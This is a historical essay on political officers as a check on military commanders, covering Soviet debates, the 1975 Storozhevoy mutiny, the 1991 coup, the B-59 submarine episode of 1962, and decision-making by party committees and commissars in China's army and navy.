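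William Odom replied that Kolkowicz was wrong about where the conflict lay. He saw little clash of values between party officials and officers, because the Bolsheviks had come to power by force and organised their party in a military spirit. Both groups prized military power for its own sake and worked together to build an economy that served it. Odom regarded political officers as part of the military, much like other officers, and thought they might well make it more effective. He held that quarrels arose mostly between the higher and lower levels within each institution, and he did not expect the generals to all agree on major questions.

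Timothy Colton, in *Commissars, Commanders, and Civilian Authority* (1979), agreed with Kolkowicz that party and army were distinct institutions. But he argued that the party organs in the forces lacked most of what they needed to control the army effectively, and that political officers had acted as the commanders' allies. He attributed the army's obedience to overlapping interests. The party let officers run their own affairs, listened to their expert advice and pursued goals that most of them shared. This was in effect a bargain, which the party might one day break.

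The evidence from ordinary units favoured Colton, though it was not very good. Connolly found that disputes between commanders and deputies in *Krasnaya Zvezda*'s stories nearly always ended happily. But the Main Political Administration supervised the newspaper, so its editors had little reason to print stories about disputes that were never resolved. Cases of deputies taking part in combat are more persuasive. In March 1969, during a border clash with China on Damansky Island, a political officer took command after the commander had been killed and a deputy commander wounded. But the CIA's analysts thought such cases were exceptional, since another line officer would normally take command.

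The three theories implied different outcomes in a crisis. Kolkowicz's suggested that political officers would side with the party against restless commanders. Colton's suggested that they would probably side with the commanders, and that the army would stay quiet as long as the party kept its side of the bargain. Odom's suggested that any serious split would divide both the party and the army.

### The mutiny on the Storozhevoy, November 1975

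The theories all dealt with political officers as a group and barely covered one who rebelled on his own. Valery Sablin was the political deputy of the Baltic Fleet frigate *Storozhevoy*. Uvarov (2025), in *Mutiny on the Storozhevoy*, describes him as a staunch communist who hoped to start a "second revolution". In early November 1975 the ship was at Riga for the anniversary of the October Revolution.

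Sablin acted on the evening of 8 November, when a third of the 194-man crew was on shore leave. According to The War Zone's *The Real-Life Hunt For Red October Happened 50 Years Ago*, he had already won over Alexander Shein, a 20-year-old sailor, and a few others. He and Shein surprised the captain and locked him up. Sablin then called the officers to a meeting and explained his plan while Shein stood outside the door. Several refused to join, and Sablin confined them too. He then won over part of the crew. One officer got off the ship and raised the alarm, and Sablin put to sea that night, earlier than he had intended.

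Soviet ships and aircraft caught up with the frigate in the Baltic the next morning. After bombs damaged its steering, some of the sailors freed the captain, Anatoly Potulny, who shot Sablin in the leg and retook the ship. A court convicted Sablin of treason, and a firing squad executed him in August 1976. Shein went to prison.

Young (1982) wrote in *Mutiny on Storozhevoy*, the first Western study of the mutiny, that the men were trying to reach Sweden to seek asylum. The Soviet government had never acknowledged the mutiny, and Young had to work from scraps of information. Uvarov's version is more convincing, partly because a man who only wanted to defect had no need to explain a revolution to the ship's officers. A ship leaving Riga for Leningrad also has to head for the open sea first, so its early course could easily have looked like an escape.

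Sablin had no power to countermand the captain, so he locked him up. His post helped him in other ways, because he knew the sailors well, talking to them about politics was his job, and nobody would have thought it odd for him to call a meeting. The party had put him on board to keep the ship loyal. The captain, some of the officers, the sailors who freed the captain and forces from outside the ship stopped him, after his own superiors and the KGB's informers had failed to do so in time. One mutiny in a fleet with hundreds of political deputies is little evidence about the others, but it does show that a loyalty check depends on the reliability of the man who carries it out. Sablin was loyal to communism as he understood it, and by 1975 he no longer thought that the leaders in Moscow represented it.

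### Officers under strain, 1988 to 1991

Under Mikhail Gorbachev, who became party leader in 1985, the bargain Colton had described began to fail. In December 1988 Gorbachev promised to cut the forces by 500,000 men, including about 100,000 career officers. He was soon also withdrawing troops from Eastern Europe, and by Reppert's account 170,000 officers and their families had no permanently assigned housing. Conscripts from several republics refused to report for duty. The government also kept sending soldiers to restore order in the republics, where many people resented them.

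Reformers wanted to take the political officers out of the army altogether. They argued that a shrinking army could spare them more easily than other officers, and that a commander whose deputy wrote reports to Moscow did not really have one-man command. Their opponents feared that the forces would fall apart without the institution meant to hold them together. In October 1990 the Soviet parliament considered a clause banning party organisations from the forces, but dropped it after failing to agree. Nikolai Shlyaga, who became head of the Main Political Administration that summer, proposed a compromise in which political deputies would answer only to the Ministry of Defence, while separate party organisations in the forces would elect their own leaders.

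Reppert judged that most senior commanders preferred to keep the political officers in roughly their existing form. The administration gave commanders access to the party, which still handed out power and privileges. If commanders had felt besieged by political officers, as Kolkowicz's account implies, they now had a good opportunity to get rid of them.

### August 1991

On 19 August 1991 eight senior officials announced that they had taken power as a State Committee for the State of Emergency. They had isolated Gorbachev at his holiday house in the Crimea. The Institute for National Strategic Studies' *The Russian Military's Role in Politics* (1995) identifies Vladimir Kryuchkov, the head of the KGB, as the probable ringleader. Marshal Dmitri Yazov, the defence minister, joined him mainly to stop a new union treaty, due to be signed the next day, that he thought would break up the country.

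The party's controls were poorly suited to detecting this plot. A suspicious report about a general could go up through the military chain, which ended with Yazov, or through the special departments, which ended with Kryuchkov, both plotters. The most obvious alternative was to report through the political officers, but their leaders did not oppose the plotters' aim of holding the union together. The system was built to protect the party leadership from the army, but it did not protect Gorbachev, who was the party's general secretary as well as the country's president.

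Yevgeny Shaposhnikov, then head of the air force, told a parliamentary hearing in February 1992 that Yazov had briefed his senior colleagues at six that morning (*Russian Supreme Soviet Investigation of the 1991 Coup*, 1996). The Institute for National Strategic Studies puts the briefing a day earlier, which is hard to reconcile with Shaposhnikov's recollection that Yazov told them the committee now existed. By the time of the hearing, Shaposhnikov commanded the armed forces of the Soviet Union's successor states and had an interest in making them look good. He testified that Yazov had said he wanted no bloodshed, and that Yazov's directive contained no instruction to use weapons against civilians.

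The commanders obeyed the order to deploy. About 5,000 men entered Moscow with more than 350 tanks and 270 armoured vehicles, and the airborne troops sent hundreds more vehicles. The best example of a refusal at this stage is in Leningrad, where the district commander, Viktor Samsonov, coordinated with the mayor and refused to send troops into the city, according to Shaposhnikov. The Institute for National Strategic Studies, however, says that Samsonov had announced the state of emergency on local television and radio and became neutral only when the coup was failing.

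The evidence on the political officers is thinner. At a meeting of the ministry's leadership before the coup, their chief had strongly opposed removing party organisations from the forces. During the coup, the military council of the air defence forces appealed to its men to support the committee, and such councils normally included the head of the political department. On 22 August, when the coup had already collapsed, the Black Sea Fleet's newspaper published an appeal on the committee's behalf. The political administration had long supervised the military press. *The Soviet Union II* (Petersen, 2003), a set of lecture notes from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, summarises John Lepingwell's view that the Main Political Administration was "actually not against the coup". Individual deputies may have behaved better than their superiors, but in these accounts no political officer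 halts a column or refuses to pass on an order.

The most important decision was whether to storm the White House, the Russian parliament building, where Boris Yeltsin, the president of the Russian republic, was leading the resistance. Around midday on 20 August, generals and KGB officials met to plan the assault. General Boris Gromov later said that nobody there refused the task he was given. Pavel Grachev, who commanded the airborne troops, thought the operation "a dubious idea" but kept his opinion to himself. In private, Grachev and Shaposhnikov were promising Yeltsin's side that they would defy an order to attack.

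The Moscow Times' *The Military's Role in Defeating the Coup* (2011), an opinion article, credits military leaders with refusing to use force, partly because the plotters would not put their orders in writing. It quotes one commander as saying that since 1988 he had received such orders only by telephone. An officer without a written order might have to take the blame for any deaths. But "refused" is probably too strong for most of them, since they obeyed every order to move and made it known, more or less quietly, that they might not obey an order to shoot.

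That was enough to influence Yazov. According to Petersen's notes, Viktor Karpukhin of the KGB's special forces and Alexander Lebed of the airborne troops warned that an assault would cause unacceptable casualties. Shaposhnikov told Yazov on 20 August that the army was doing something wrong. That night General Vladislav Achalov, a deputy defence minister who had helped to plan the attack, reported on the size of the crowd around the building, and Yazov ordered the troops to halt. Three civilians had died in a clash with armoured vehicles, but the assault never took place. The next morning the ministry's leadership agreed to withdraw the troops from Moscow.

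The Institute for National Strategic Studies mostly credits the crowd, because Yazov feared a bloodbath and perhaps a civil war. This seems right, but the crowd could deter him only because he and his generals did not want to kill the people in it, or feared that their soldiers would refuse to. The restraint came from commanders who had doubts and from Yazov himself, who as minister was at the top of the ordinary chain of command. Refusal became common at lower levels as the union collapsed. *Military Defection During the Collapse of the Soviet Union* compares all 15 republics and finds that subordinates defected in 13 and commanders in three.

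Colton's account of the political officers fits the events best. Their leaders sided with the senior commanders before the coup and did nothing visible to resist it. His idea of a bargain also helps to explain why so many generals were discontented, although Yazov's own motive was the union treaty. Kolkowicz wrote in 1982 that the army would be able, and probably willing, to take power in a transition. He was partly right, since the defence minister joined a seizure of power once the party had weakened. But the head of the KGB led it, and most generals did not seem eager to govern. Odom was right that the army would not act as a unified force. In Petersen's summary, senior officers leaned towards conservative leaders and junior officers towards democratic reform. There was little room in any of the three theories for a crisis in which the party leader was the target and it was unclear what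 loyalty to the party required.

### Abolition and revival

Yazov and most of the other plotters went to prison, and Shaposhnikov became defence minister. Vladimir Lopatin, a deputy working on military reform, told the Los Angeles Times (1991) on 26 August that the army was polarised and had to get rid of its party cells quickly. Shaposhnikov banned the activity of all political parties in the forces. He also cancelled instructions that had required commanders to report to the party's Central Committee when political tension rose. Konstantin Kobets, a general who had sided with Yeltsin, chaired the commission that reviewed officers' conduct. By his count, the ministry removed 31 senior commanders and discharged 316 generals and officers. Shaposhnikov removed men who had organised meetings in support of the plotters' committee or taken action against soldiers who opposed it. He said that he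 had not punished men merely for obeying the alert.

He also introduced a second-signature rule of his own. He told the hearing that under the old system senior officers had moved regiments by word of mouth. From then on, the president and parliament had to approve such movements, and both the commander-in-chief and the chief of the General Staff had to sign the written order. He wanted it to be clear who was giving the order and who was responsible for it. Both signatories were professional soldiers, and he did not explain what would happen if one of them refused.

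Speakers at the hearing also discussed whether soldiers should be free to refuse criminal orders. Kobets thought no army could storm a position if each soldier judged his orders first. Shaposhnikov agreed but said new regulations would make a commander responsible for the legality of his orders as well as for carrying them out.

The political deputies disappeared in 1991. According to Allen and colleagues, the Russian army replaced them with assistant commanders for "education work", who served mainly as counsellors and chaplains and had no special training as political officers.

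Vladimir Putin created a new Main Military-Political Directorate by decree in July 2018. Nikolsky (2018), in *Defense Ministry Establishes Main Military Political Department*, reported that its head would be a deputy defence minister. The first was General Andrei Kartapolov, who had commanded Russian forces in Syria and had never worked in political indoctrination. The Institute for the Study of War (2019) cited a ministry adviser's statement that the directorate would place officers in units down to company level, with their own chain of command. The Moscow Times (2018) quoted a military journalist, Vladimir Scherbakov, who pointed out that the Soviet version had worked in the interests of the Communist Party. Russia no longer had a ruling communist party, so the new officers presumably had to be loyal to the state or to Putin. In September 2020 Putin extended "military and political work"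 to the National Guard, according to The Moscow Times (2020).

The directorate grew a great deal during the war in Ukraine. Its current head, Viktor Goremykin, said in May 2026 that the staff of its bodies had more than tripled, mostly through new posts in the units, but he gave no totals. Eurasia Daily Monitor's *Concerned About Army's Loyalty, Putin Boosts Role of Political Commissars* interprets the growth as a sign that Putin doubts his commanders. It may be right, but a long and costly war also gives a government ordinary reasons to hire more people to look after morale and discipline. Goremykin also said that political officers frequently take command in critical situations. Taking over from a missing commander, as the political officer on Damansky Island did, is different from overruling one who is present, which Russia's new political officers so far have no power to do.

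## The political officer aboard submarine B-59, October 1962

By 1962 a Soviet political deputy had no power to block his commander's orders. But in a widely told story from the Cuban missile crisis, Ivan Maslennikov, the political deputy aboard the submarine B-59, had a vote on whether to fire a nuclear torpedo.

In Arms Control Wonk's *Vasili Alexandrovich Arkipov* (2010), the American arms control expert Michael Krepon wrote that the captain and Maslennikov agreed with a third officer, Vasily Arkhipov, that if they could not reach Moscow, they would fire only if all three consented. In his account, the other two voted to fire on 27 October and Arkhipov voted against. Krepon added that oral histories are only as good as the memories behind them, and asked readers to correct him. The witnesses' accounts give good reason to doubt much of his version.

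### The hunt

B-59 was one of four diesel submarines that left northern Russia on 1 October 1962 for the Cuban port of Mariel. *Confrontation in the Sargasso Sea* (Drent, 2003), which compares Russian memoirs with American naval records, reports that each submarine carried a torpedo with a 15-kiloton nuclear warhead and a special officer to look after it. Valentin Savitsky commanded B-59. The four submarines belonged to one brigade, whose staff officers were divided among them, and Arkhipov, the brigade's chief of staff, was aboard B-59.

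President Kennedy announced a naval blockade of Cuba on 22 October. A patrol aircraft sighted B-59 three days later, and a group of ships led by the aircraft carrier *Randolph* closed in. The Americans did not know about the nuclear torpedoes. On 27 October their aircraft, and later their destroyers, dropped small explosive charges meant as a signal to surface.

Washington had explained this signal to Moscow, but it is unclear whether the explanation reached Savitsky. Drent writes that Savitsky received it by radio. The National Security Archive (2012), a Washington research group that has collected much of the evidence, reports that the submarine commanders denied ever receiving it. If they were right, Savitsky had no reliable way to tell the signal from an attack that had missed.

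By then the boat's batteries were almost flat and only the emergency lighting worked. The temperature was 45 to 50°C in most compartments, carbon dioxide was building up, and men were fainting at their posts. That evening B-59 surfaced in the dark among the American ships.

### What each witness could see

Vadim Orlov, a 25-year-old lieutenant who led the radio interception team, was inside the hull. His account, reproduced in the National Security Archive's *Recollections of Vadim Orlov (USSR Submarine B-59)*, comes from a 2002 book by the Russian journalist Alexander Mozgovoi. Orlov places the crisis underwater, after about four hours of explosions. Savitsky, who had also failed to contact Moscow, lost his temper after a blast stronger than the rest. He sent for the officer in charge of the nuclear torpedo and ordered him to ready it. He shouted that war might already have started and that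 "we will die, but we will sink them all".

In Orlov's account, Savitsky then controlled his anger, consulted Arkhipov and Maslennikov, and decided to surface. Orlov does not describe a vote or report what either man advised. He also does not say where he was at the time, though he may well have been close enough to hear the shouting, since he had been helping the navigator plot the American ships earlier in the hunt.

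Arkhipov was on the bridge, at the top of the conning tower, once the boat had surfaced. He spoke about it at a Moscow conference after Savitsky had died and a year before his own death. His *Presentation at the Conference on the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Arkhipov, 1997) describes aircraft passing 20 to 30 metres overhead and firing their cannon, and a searchlight that blinded the men on the bridge. He said that a captain might instinctively have ordered an emergency dive, and that once the boat was under water nobody would have asked whether the aircraft had been shooting at it or beside it. "That is war," he added. But by Arkhipov's account, Savitsky was too dazzled to give any orders, and when he could see again it was clear that the aircraft was firing past the boat.

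Arkhipov was the best-placed witness but a reluctant one. He was answering a 1995 newspaper article by Mozgovoi about the nuclear torpedo, and he called the article part of a plan to destroy the Soviet armed forces. He left out Savitsky's call for the torpedo but did not deny it. He also left out Maslennikov and anything he had done himself.

Ryurik Ketov commanded another of the four boats, B-4, so he saw none of this. In a 2012 interview that the National Security Archive (2022) summarises, he said that what Arkhipov had described as a hypothetical actually happened. In his account, Savitsky thought the Americans were attacking, called for an urgent dive and ordered the nuclear torpedo prepared. The signals officer and his equipment blocked the narrow stairway and slowed Savitsky's way down. Arkhipov, still on the tower, saw that the Americans were signalling, called Savitsky back and calmed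 him down. Ketov said the order never reached the officer in charge of the torpedo.

Anatoly Leonenko, who commanded B-59's torpedo unit, and Viktor Mikhailov, who worked in navigation, published their recollections in a Russian collection in 2012. Peace News, a British pacifist paper, retells their accounts from the historian Serhii Plokhy's book *Nuclear Folly*. Both agree with Orlov that Savitsky ordered the torpedo prepared while the boat was submerged and then changed his mind. Leonenko also describes a second alarm on the surface. In his version, Savitsky did reach the control room and ordered the torpedo readied against the destroyer *Cony*. The signals officer, coming down after him, was the one who got stuck. Arkhipov, still above, saw the *Cony* flashing an apology for the aircraft's behaviour and shouted down to stop the preparations.

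Leonenko's account of the surface alarm differs from Ketov's on who got stuck and how far the order was passed on. Leonenko is the better witness on the second point, since he was in charge of the boat's torpedoes and Ketov was on a different submarine. But the nuclear torpedo had its own officer, and the order may have reached Leonenko's men but not him. Neither Leonenko nor Mikhailov witnessed the exchange on the tower, so they must have heard about it from others.

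Gary Slaughter, the American signaller aboard the *Cony*, supports some of this. He remembered sending the apology, and he remembered the aircraft dropping incendiary devices that gave off blinding flashes to trigger its cameras. The flashes may explain the reports of cannon fire, which have puzzled historians. Drent points out that the carrier's Tracker aircraft had no machine guns and that their crews' reports mention no firing. Slaughter was describing a different type of aircraft, a Neptune, but men who had just come up from a dark, stifling hull could easily have mistaken flares for shells.

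No document from the time mentions the incident, including the report that the commanders drafted for their superiors in Moscow in December 1962, probably with Arkhipov as the main author. They had every reason to hide it, so the omission proves little, but the entire story rests on what ageing men said more than 30 years later. Savitsky probably called for the nuclear torpedo at least once, because three men from his own boat say so. The conning-tower scene is less certain, though it fits well with Arkhipov's own talk, and he had no wish to support Mozgovoi's story.

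The vote has much weaker support. It appears in press coverage of a conference in Havana in October 2002, where Orlov spoke. In *40 Years After Missile Crisis, Players Swap Stories in Cuba*, a Washington Post report, Sullivan reports him as saying that three officers had to approve and that "two wanted to shoot, the third said no". Orlov may have said more in Havana than he had in the book, but reporters gave different accounts. In *Soviets Close to Using A-Bomb in 1962 Crisis, Forum Is Told*, Lloyd wrote in the Boston Globe that a cooler-headed officer persuaded one of the captains to wait for instructions from Moscow. Isachenkov, who covered Mozgovoi's book for the Associated Press, wrote that the captain controlled his own anger.

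### Who had to approve the nuclear torpedo

The written instructions that Arkhipov quoted in 1997 allowed a captain to use conventional weapons on the order of the navy's commander-in-chief, or if the submarine came under armed attack. He did not quote a rule for the nuclear torpedo. According to Mozgovoi's book, as Drent reports it, a captain could use that weapon only on a special order from the minister of defence. A book by the American writer Peter Huchthausen includes an invented conversation in which the head of the navy permits its use against an attack. Later in Huchthausen's book, a captain opens his secret instructions and finds the same rule that Mozgovoi gives.

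The National Security Archive's 2012 account describes looser oral instructions to the captains to use the torpedo if the Americans attacked and holed the hull. A captain could have received both these and the strict written rule, and would then have had to decide which his superiors meant. In *Подводники в Карибском кризисе*, a Russian history of the submarines' part in the crisis, Komarov (2022) rejects any such confusion. He insists that the commanders knew the rules for both kinds of weapon exactly and had them in their battle orders. Komarov is openly defending the submariners against what he regards as American legends, but historians could check the written orders if Russia declassified them.

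None of these versions gives a political deputy or a brigade chief of staff a role in the decision to fire, and none would clearly have allowed a launch on 27 October. Moscow had sent no order, and B-59's hull was sound enough for the boat to dive and escape two days later. Even if the three officers had voted unanimously to fire, they would probably have been violating their orders.

The claim that all three had to consent nevertheless has some serious support. Svetlana Savranskaya, the National Security Archive historian who interviewed Ketov, has said that two other officers would have had to confirm Savitsky's order. Peace News treats the requirement as fact. Such a requirement would also explain why Orlov names these two men as the ones Savitsky consulted. But a captain about to surface among enemy warships had good reason to talk to the brigade's chief of staff and his own political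 deputy anyway, and under one-man command he could ask for their advice without being bound by it. Krepon's version instead involves a private promise between three officers, which was not a navy rule and would have bound nobody on the other boats.

Some writers add that the other three submarines needed only two approvals, so it was lucky that Arkhipov was on B-59. The Past, a history magazine, says the second approval belonged to the second most senior officer on board. It also says the captain was authorised to use the torpedo if he believed he was under attack, which is hard to reconcile with needing anyone's approval. The National Interest's *The Cuban Missile Crisis (Thanks to 1 Submarine) Could Have Ended Very Differently* (2018) gives the second approval to the political officer. That would mean the party had quietly given the commissars' successors a veto over nuclear weapons at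 sea, 20 years after abolishing the commissars. This is possible, since a nuclear torpedo was a new and frightening weapon to entrust to a captain. But it would be such a large exception to one-man command that one would want to see the order, and neither magazine cites one.

Even if firing the torpedo required three approvals, the captain, Savitsky, may have been free to prepare it on his own authority. He ordered his men to prepare it, and no witness describes an order to fire. The National Interest's *En Route to Cuba, a Russian Submarine Almost Destroyed the World* notes that the warhead needed some preparation, and that some people read the order as a brief loss of temper.

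### Did Maslennikov agree to launch?

The National Interest's 2018 article says without qualification that Maslennikov "concurred with the order". Orlov, whom it cites for Savitsky's outburst, wrote only that the captain consulted Maslennikov and Arkhipov before deciding to surface. The stronger claim may have arisen from the idea that all three men had to agree. If the captain wanted to fire and Arkhipov stopped him, Maslennikov must have been the second vote in favour, but that follows only if there was a vote.

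Orlov's account could just as easily support the opposite conclusion. Savitsky consulted two men and then took the cautious course, so perhaps both urged him to. Perhaps Maslennikov said nothing useful. The consultation may not have been about the torpedo, because a submarine with flat batteries and fainting men had to surface soon whatever anyone thought. Komarov maintains that all the submarines surfaced because they needed to recharge, not to obey the American signals.

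Maslennikov, the political officer, has no part in the conning-tower version, in which Savitsky, Arkhipov and the signals officer went up to the bridge and Arkhipov intervened. If the danger was greatest on the bridge, Maslennikov was below and nobody consulted him.

### Arkhipov's rank, place and information

Arkhipov was well placed to stop Savitsky without a formal veto. Orlov lists both men as captains second rank, but Arkhipov was also the brigade's chief of staff, and Drent describes him as sharing command. Peace News overstates his role by calling him the commander of all four boats. Savitsky would have been used to taking him seriously, and a junior officer who shouted the same words down the tower might not have persuaded him.

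Arkhipov also had information that Savitsky lacked, because from the bridge he could see the signal lamp and tell that the aircraft was not hitting the boat. If he had followed Savitsky down at once, he would have had the same rank and vote but no better idea of what was happening. Three officers voting in the control room, after hours of heat and bad air, could all have made the same mistake. By Leonenko's account, Arkhipov had the chance to correct Savitsky's mistake only because a man got stuck in a hatchway and an American destroyer sent an apology.

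If the story is right, Arkhipov acted as a check on the use of force while on the tower. He asked whether the Americans were really attacking and, when he saw that they were not, got the captain to stop. We don't know what the political officer, the other supposed approver, contributed. In Orlov's version, the two of them may only have given an angry captain a few minutes to calm down, which could have mattered a great deal.

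The Soviet leadership had no reason to want a tired captain to start a nuclear war by mistake. A political officer should therefore have told Savitsky not to fire, whether he cared only about the party's interests or only about the lives at stake. So even a full record of Maslennikov's advice might not show which of these concerns guided him.

The other submarines provide little evidence of whether political officers made a difference. Savranskaya (2005), in *New sources on the role of Soviet submarines in the Cuban missile crisis*, concludes that conditions at sea might have led commanders to contemplate using nuclear weapons more than once. B-36 and B-130 also had to surface in front of American destroyers, without Arkhipov on board. According to Drent, B-130's captain prepared to fire torpedoes when a sailor on the destroyer *Blandy* trained a gun on him, though Drent does not specify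 which kind of torpedoes. Neither boat fired. All four submarines presumably had political deputies, and none launched a nuclear torpedo, so there is no boat without a political officer for comparison.

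## How party committees and paired leaders decide in the Chinese army

A political officer on a Chinese warship certainly has a vote, though it is doubtful whether Maslennikov had one aboard B-59. In the People's Liberation Army (PLA), which includes China's navy and air force, the members of a unit's party committee vote on the unit's major decisions, so the second approval comes from the committee as well as the political officer.

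### From Gutian to the current regulations

The Chinese Communists founded their own army in 1927, after their alliance with the Nationalists collapsed. Many of its officers and men had served the Nationalists or warlords, and party leaders worried about their loyalty, as Li explains in *The People’s Liberation Army as a Party Army* (2022). The Bolsheviks had worried similarly about tsarist officers. During the alliance, advisers from the Communist International, the Moscow-based league of communist parties, had already introduced the role of political officer to China.

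Mao Zedong added party committees to battalions and regiments at Sanwan in 1927 to maintain morale and keep retreating units together, according to Quanticle (2024), a blogger who reviewed *Party on the Bridge*, a report on China's naval commissars. At a conference in Gutian in 1929, Mao gave the committees a central part in building up the party and teaching communism to soldiers and civilians. Lim (2026), in *Should Modern Western Militaries Have Political Commissars?*, traces both the party's absolute leadership of the army and the principle that "the Party commands the gun" to Gutian. The Red Army also appointed its first commissars in 1929.

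Chinese leaders took away commissars' equal standing with commanders only once, for a short period in the late 1930s, while Soviet leaders did so three times. The Strategist's *How China commands its 'people's army'* (2023) reports that disloyalty rose almost immediately and that Mao soon restored the old system, but it gives no figures. The party was also arguing at the time about how closely to work with the Nationalists against Japan, which could have divided the army whatever the commissars' standing.

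Most PLA officers now belong to the party, so the original worry about men from other armies disappeared long ago. The Soviet Presidium abolished commissars in 1942, citing a similar change, but the Chinese leadership has kept them and continued to add rules. In June 2020 the Politburo approved 79 articles on party building in the military. In an interview about the articles, translated by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, officials of the CMC's Political Work Department said the primary task was to ensure the party's absolute leadership over the armed forces. The articles also specify which party body is in charge when a unit leaves on a combat mission or joins others for training.

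Political officers serve at every level from the company up. Allen and colleagues list political instructors in companies, political directors in battalions, and commissars in regiments and larger units. A company has a party branch, a battalion has a "grassroots" committee, and regiments and larger units have a full party committee, whose standing committee usually has five or six members. The commissar is normally the party committee's secretary, but a commander who was once a political officer may take the post instead, as Qiao Qingchen did in the air force and Ye Fei did in the navy.

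### A major order, from proposal to signature

Suppose the invented square is in a Chinese city and a brigade commander proposes to clear it. According to *PLA Army Political Officer System Presents Vulnerabilities* (2025), a US Army study, the staff would draft the plan, the party committee would review it, the political commissar would approve it for the party, and the commander would give the final approval.

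The staff first work out the routes, the number of soldiers and the rules for opening fire. The commissar, as secretary, then brings the plan to the standing committee. Its members are nominally equal, whatever their ranks, and Li says they discuss the plan and then vote. If they vote in favour, the commissar and the commander also approve it, and the order goes out. Li also says the commissar has the power to co-sign the commander's orders, because the two men hold the same grade.

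The two leaders then divide the work. The commander is responsible for carrying out military decisions, so he directs the troops in the square. The commissar is responsible for political work, which includes explaining the mission to the soldiers and keeping up their discipline and fighting spirit. Since 2003, the army's political work regulations have also stressed what they call the operational functions of this work, such as influencing public opinion and the enemy's morale. After the vote, the commissar's job is to help the operation succeed, much as it was under Trotsky.

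But a commissar cannot block a plan alone when the committee votes. In a committee of five, a plan needs three votes, so he needs two allies to defeat it. If he loses, he and the commander should both accept the result as final, according to the US Army study. The study also describes major decisions as requiring consensus between the two men, but it does not explain what happens when a majority overrules one of them. If the vote is final, the commissar cannot stop the order afterwards by refusing to sign it.

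The commander also can't stop the order by declining to draft it, because the committee can vote to clear the square against his advice, and he then has to carry out the decision. The party needs to replace him only if he defies the vote, which gives it control over reluctant generals that a countersignature does not. The vote can also help the people in the square, since three cautious members can stop a commander who is eager to clear it.

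It is hard to tell how often committees divide in this way. Quanticle notes that members usually discuss a matter at length beforehand, which makes the vote a formality. A commander who learns before the vote that he will lose has good reason to change or drop his proposal. The minutes would then show a unanimous vote for a plan that members had argued over for days.

### When the commander may decide alone

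Suppose instead that shells start falling on the brigade while it is marching at night. There is no time for the party committee to meet, so the commander orders his guns to fire back and sends the column down another road. The commissar may be there and may object, but the commander does not need his approval.

Li calls this the "authority to command according to circumstances" and finds it in a 2015 handbook from the air force's publishing house. It applies in crisis and war. At a later meeting, the commander must report to the party committee on how he used the authority and what he achieved. According to the US Army study, which cites an entry in a Chinese military encyclopedia, either the commander or the political officer can make such a decision. Lim agrees with Li that the authority belongs to the commander, which is also more consistent with the commander's responsibility for operations.

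What counts as an emergency is less clear. Shellfire obviously does, but a crowd throwing stones at a convoy might not, and "times of war" could cover every decision in a campaign lasting months. The commander presumably has to judge for himself, and the committee may disagree with him afterwards. He could use the exception to avoid a vote he expected to lose, or he might call a meeting even under fire so that he couldn't be blamed alone for the decision.

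The exception weakens the safeguard against a mistaken use of force because it removes the second approval when officers are frightened and short of information, as Savitsky was in 1962. If a captain in his position fired a nuclear torpedo, a committee meeting the next day would be too late to prevent it. The commissar could still calm the captain down, as Arkhipov is said to have done, but he would have to rely on personal influence rather than a committee vote.

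### Who decides what aboard a warship

The navy is the best-studied example, largely because American captains meet Chinese warships at sea and want to know who is in charge. *Party on the Bridge* (Benson and Yang, 2020), a CSIS report, covers commissars on ships and submarines. According to Quanticle's review of the report, a ship's party committee has five or six members: the captain, the political commissar, a deputy political officer, and the executive officers in charge of operations and logistics.

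In routine operations the commissar complements the captain by looking after morale and readiness, work that an executive officer or a senior enlisted sailor would do on an American ship. In combat he is meant to advise the captain and remind him of the party's main objectives. All "major issues" go to the committee for a vote, but little public guidance explains what makes an issue major or what happens if the members disagree about whether to vote. For example, the captain might be able to change course to follow an American destroyer on his own authority, but need the committee's approval to pass within 50 metres of it.

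Lim and Quanticle use a scene from *Operation Red Sea*, a 2018 film that the navy helped to produce, to show how a commander and commissar should work together. A captain has civilians aboard and has lost contact with a group of marines ashore. He can't decide whether to wait for the marines or move his ship out of danger. The commissar takes him aside and stresses the political importance of keeping the civilians safe. The captain moves the ship farther out and sends a drone to help the marines. The commissar argues for caution on the party's behalf, but the captain makes the decision himself, without a vote. The film is fiction, and the navy had an interest in showing its officers getting along.

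USNI News' *Political Commissars on Chinese Warships Play Crucial Role* (2020) reports the view of Benson, a US Navy commander, that a confrontational manoeuvre by a Chinese ship or aircraft may be a commissar's decision rather than the work of a "rogue commander". If he is right, the second approver sometimes adds to the danger because the party wants to send a message. This is only a possibility, and confirming it would require knowing what the officers on a particular bridge said to each other.

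The arrangement can also mislead foreign captains. A Chinese captain who agrees to something over the radio may have to put it to his committee, which can overrule him. The Americans may then think he is indecisive or dishonest. Quanticle also warns that Chinese officers, because they are used to collective decisions, may mistake one American captain's blunder for a deliberate provocation.

China's submarines have sometimes carried an additional senior officer. Jamestown Foundation's *Trust, Confidence, and Competency in PLA Navy Submarine Command* describes a 1989 training mission, the first by a Chinese nuclear submarine beyond the "first island chain", the line of islands off China's coast. Yang Xi, who was the commander of the submarine's base and not a commissar, went along as head of a temporary party committee. The navy regarded such voyages as highly sensitive and wanted extra political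 and operational supervision.

### Training, and the commissar at Johnson South Reef

A commissar who knows nothing about ships can't easily tell whether a captain's plan is reckless. Early Soviet commissars had the same problem. The Chinese navy has tried to deal with it since 2014, when party leader Xi Jinping returned to Gutian for a conference on political work. Commissars now have to study naval operations and pass examinations, which Medill National Security Zone's *Political commissars are a mainstay of the Chinese navy* describes as similar to the ones captains take.

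Since mid-2018 the navy has also given commissars the title of "mission commander", which it had previously reserved for military commanders. Yang, Benson's co-author, thinks commissars' training allows them to plan and even lead combat operations, according to RSIS's *Political Commissars are a Mainstay of the Chinese Navy* (2020). A better-trained commissar should be harder to fool. But a second opinion is most useful when it is independent, and a commissar who learned tactics from the same instructors as the captain is more likely to make the same mistakes.

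The training also prepares the political commissar to take over if the commander is incapacitated. Lim gives an example from March 1988, when Chinese and Vietnamese forces fought at Johnson South Reef in the Spratly Islands. He writes that the political commissar of the frigate *Yingtan* replaced the captain in directing operations there, but does not explain what had happened to the captain.

The *Yingtan*'s commissar, like the Soviet political officer who took command on Damansky Island in 1969, kept a fight going when the usual commander could not lead it. That is useful to a navy, but it has nothing to do with restraint. A commissar who takes the captain's place leaves the ship with one leader and no second approver until someone else fills the commissar's role.

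### Who has the upper hand

The commander and commissar have the same grade, which in the PLA is separate from rank and matters more for comparing posts, but one may have more influence than the other. The commissar's best-known advantage is his say in the commander's career, though the sources disagree about its extent. Lim writes that the commissar does not formally appraise the commander but does give the commander's superior his views on the commander's performance. The US Army study says that the commissar does not provide specific input into the evaluation, but that he does report on the commander's loyalty and obedience to party policy.

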